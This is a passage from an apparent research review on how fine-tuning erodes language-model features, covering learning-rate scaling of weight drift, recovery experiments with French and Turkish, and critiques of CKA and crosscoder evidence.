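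- If the steps go in random directions, they mostly cancel out. The weight moves only about η√t, so it takes (D/η)² steps to move a distance D.

Lowering the learning rate tenfold should make a change with a steady cause take ten times as long, and a change caused by noise a hundred times as long. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The time until the models stopped writing deleted forms scaled as expected for a steady cause, while the time until the representations decayed scaled as expected for noise.

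Another test used a training objective that ignored tokens whose scores were already low enough. The models stopped suppressing the deleted forms further, but the representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression was not the cause. Strong weight decay made the models lose the representations sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delayed or prevented this.

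In the feature-reader model, features absent from the new data, like the deleted forms here, would have stayed the same. In a transformer, these features depend on shared weights that fine-tuning keeps changing, so they can drift even though the new data doesn't push them in a particular direction.

By the same arithmetic, a lower learning rate η should do less damage for the same change in behaviour. If training lasts just long enough to change the output, the number of steps t is proportional to 1/η, so the random movement η√t is proportional to √η. A learning rate ten times lower would then reduce the random movement by a factor of about three, even though training takes ten times as many steps.

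This may reconcile the slow loss with the 96% recovery that Zheng and colleagues found. Their fine-tuning lasted 62,500 steps but started at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the standard rate in the grammar experiments. If the squared rule also holds here, their whole run would cause only as much random movement as about 156 steps at the higher rate. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ so much, but it suggests that Zheng and colleagues may have measured their model long before the slow loss would have become visible.

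Luo and colleagues also pretrained an eight-layer transformer on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of real French sentences became more like those of French sentences with shuffled words only after about 100 steps. When the researchers put French back into the training data before that point, the model recovered it immediately. When they put it back later, the model relearned French much less well, which is good evidence that it had lost something useful. They found the same pattern with English and Turkish.

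The gap between suppression and loss was much less consistent in larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to use particular code formats, and found a similar gap only in some cases. It is therefore still unclear how soon a large model starts to lose features in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

Limited capacity, like noise, may cause real loss. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's limited capacity sets a lower bound on forgetting, although replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting. The paper defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, so it does not show which features the model loses. But if a model has no room for both the old and the new material, no prompt or readout can recover everything.

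### Following features instead of scores

Few of these studies look at individual features, and the evidence for the broadest claim about damage inside large models is weak. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) reports that representations in the middle layers of ten open models collapsed after training on code, mathematics and medical questions in turn. The evidence is a centered kernel alignment (CKA) similarity of 0.41 to 0.61 between the old and new activations, but CKA can be just as low when a feature grows as when it vanishes.

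Lundstrom-Imanov also copied the original activations into the fine-tuned models to see how much performance returned. This could restore performance whether the features had rotated or disappeared, so it does not distinguish the two cases. Lundstrom-Imanov ran no probe or relearning test. The paper also describes the learning rate as both constant and decaying, and gives results for ten closed models without explaining how the author could fine-tune them, so it deserves little weight.

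Crosscoders could provide more direct evidence, since they give each feature a vector in every checkpoint. *Crosscoding Through Time* used them to compare checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. One feature responded to the word piece "-ans", as in "vans". The earliest checkpoint accounted for 53% of the feature's total effect on the output across the three checkpoints, the middle one for 33% and the last for 15%. A decline like this could mean that the feature's vector shrank or that later layers used it less.

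All three checkpoints came from a single pretraining run, so there was also no separate old task to test the model on. Lindsey and colleagues did compare a language model before and after fine-tuning, but they did not connect the features that changed to abilities the model had lost. Making that connection would require a crosscoder trained on several fine-tuning checkpoints, along with probes and relearning tests for the abilities those features support.
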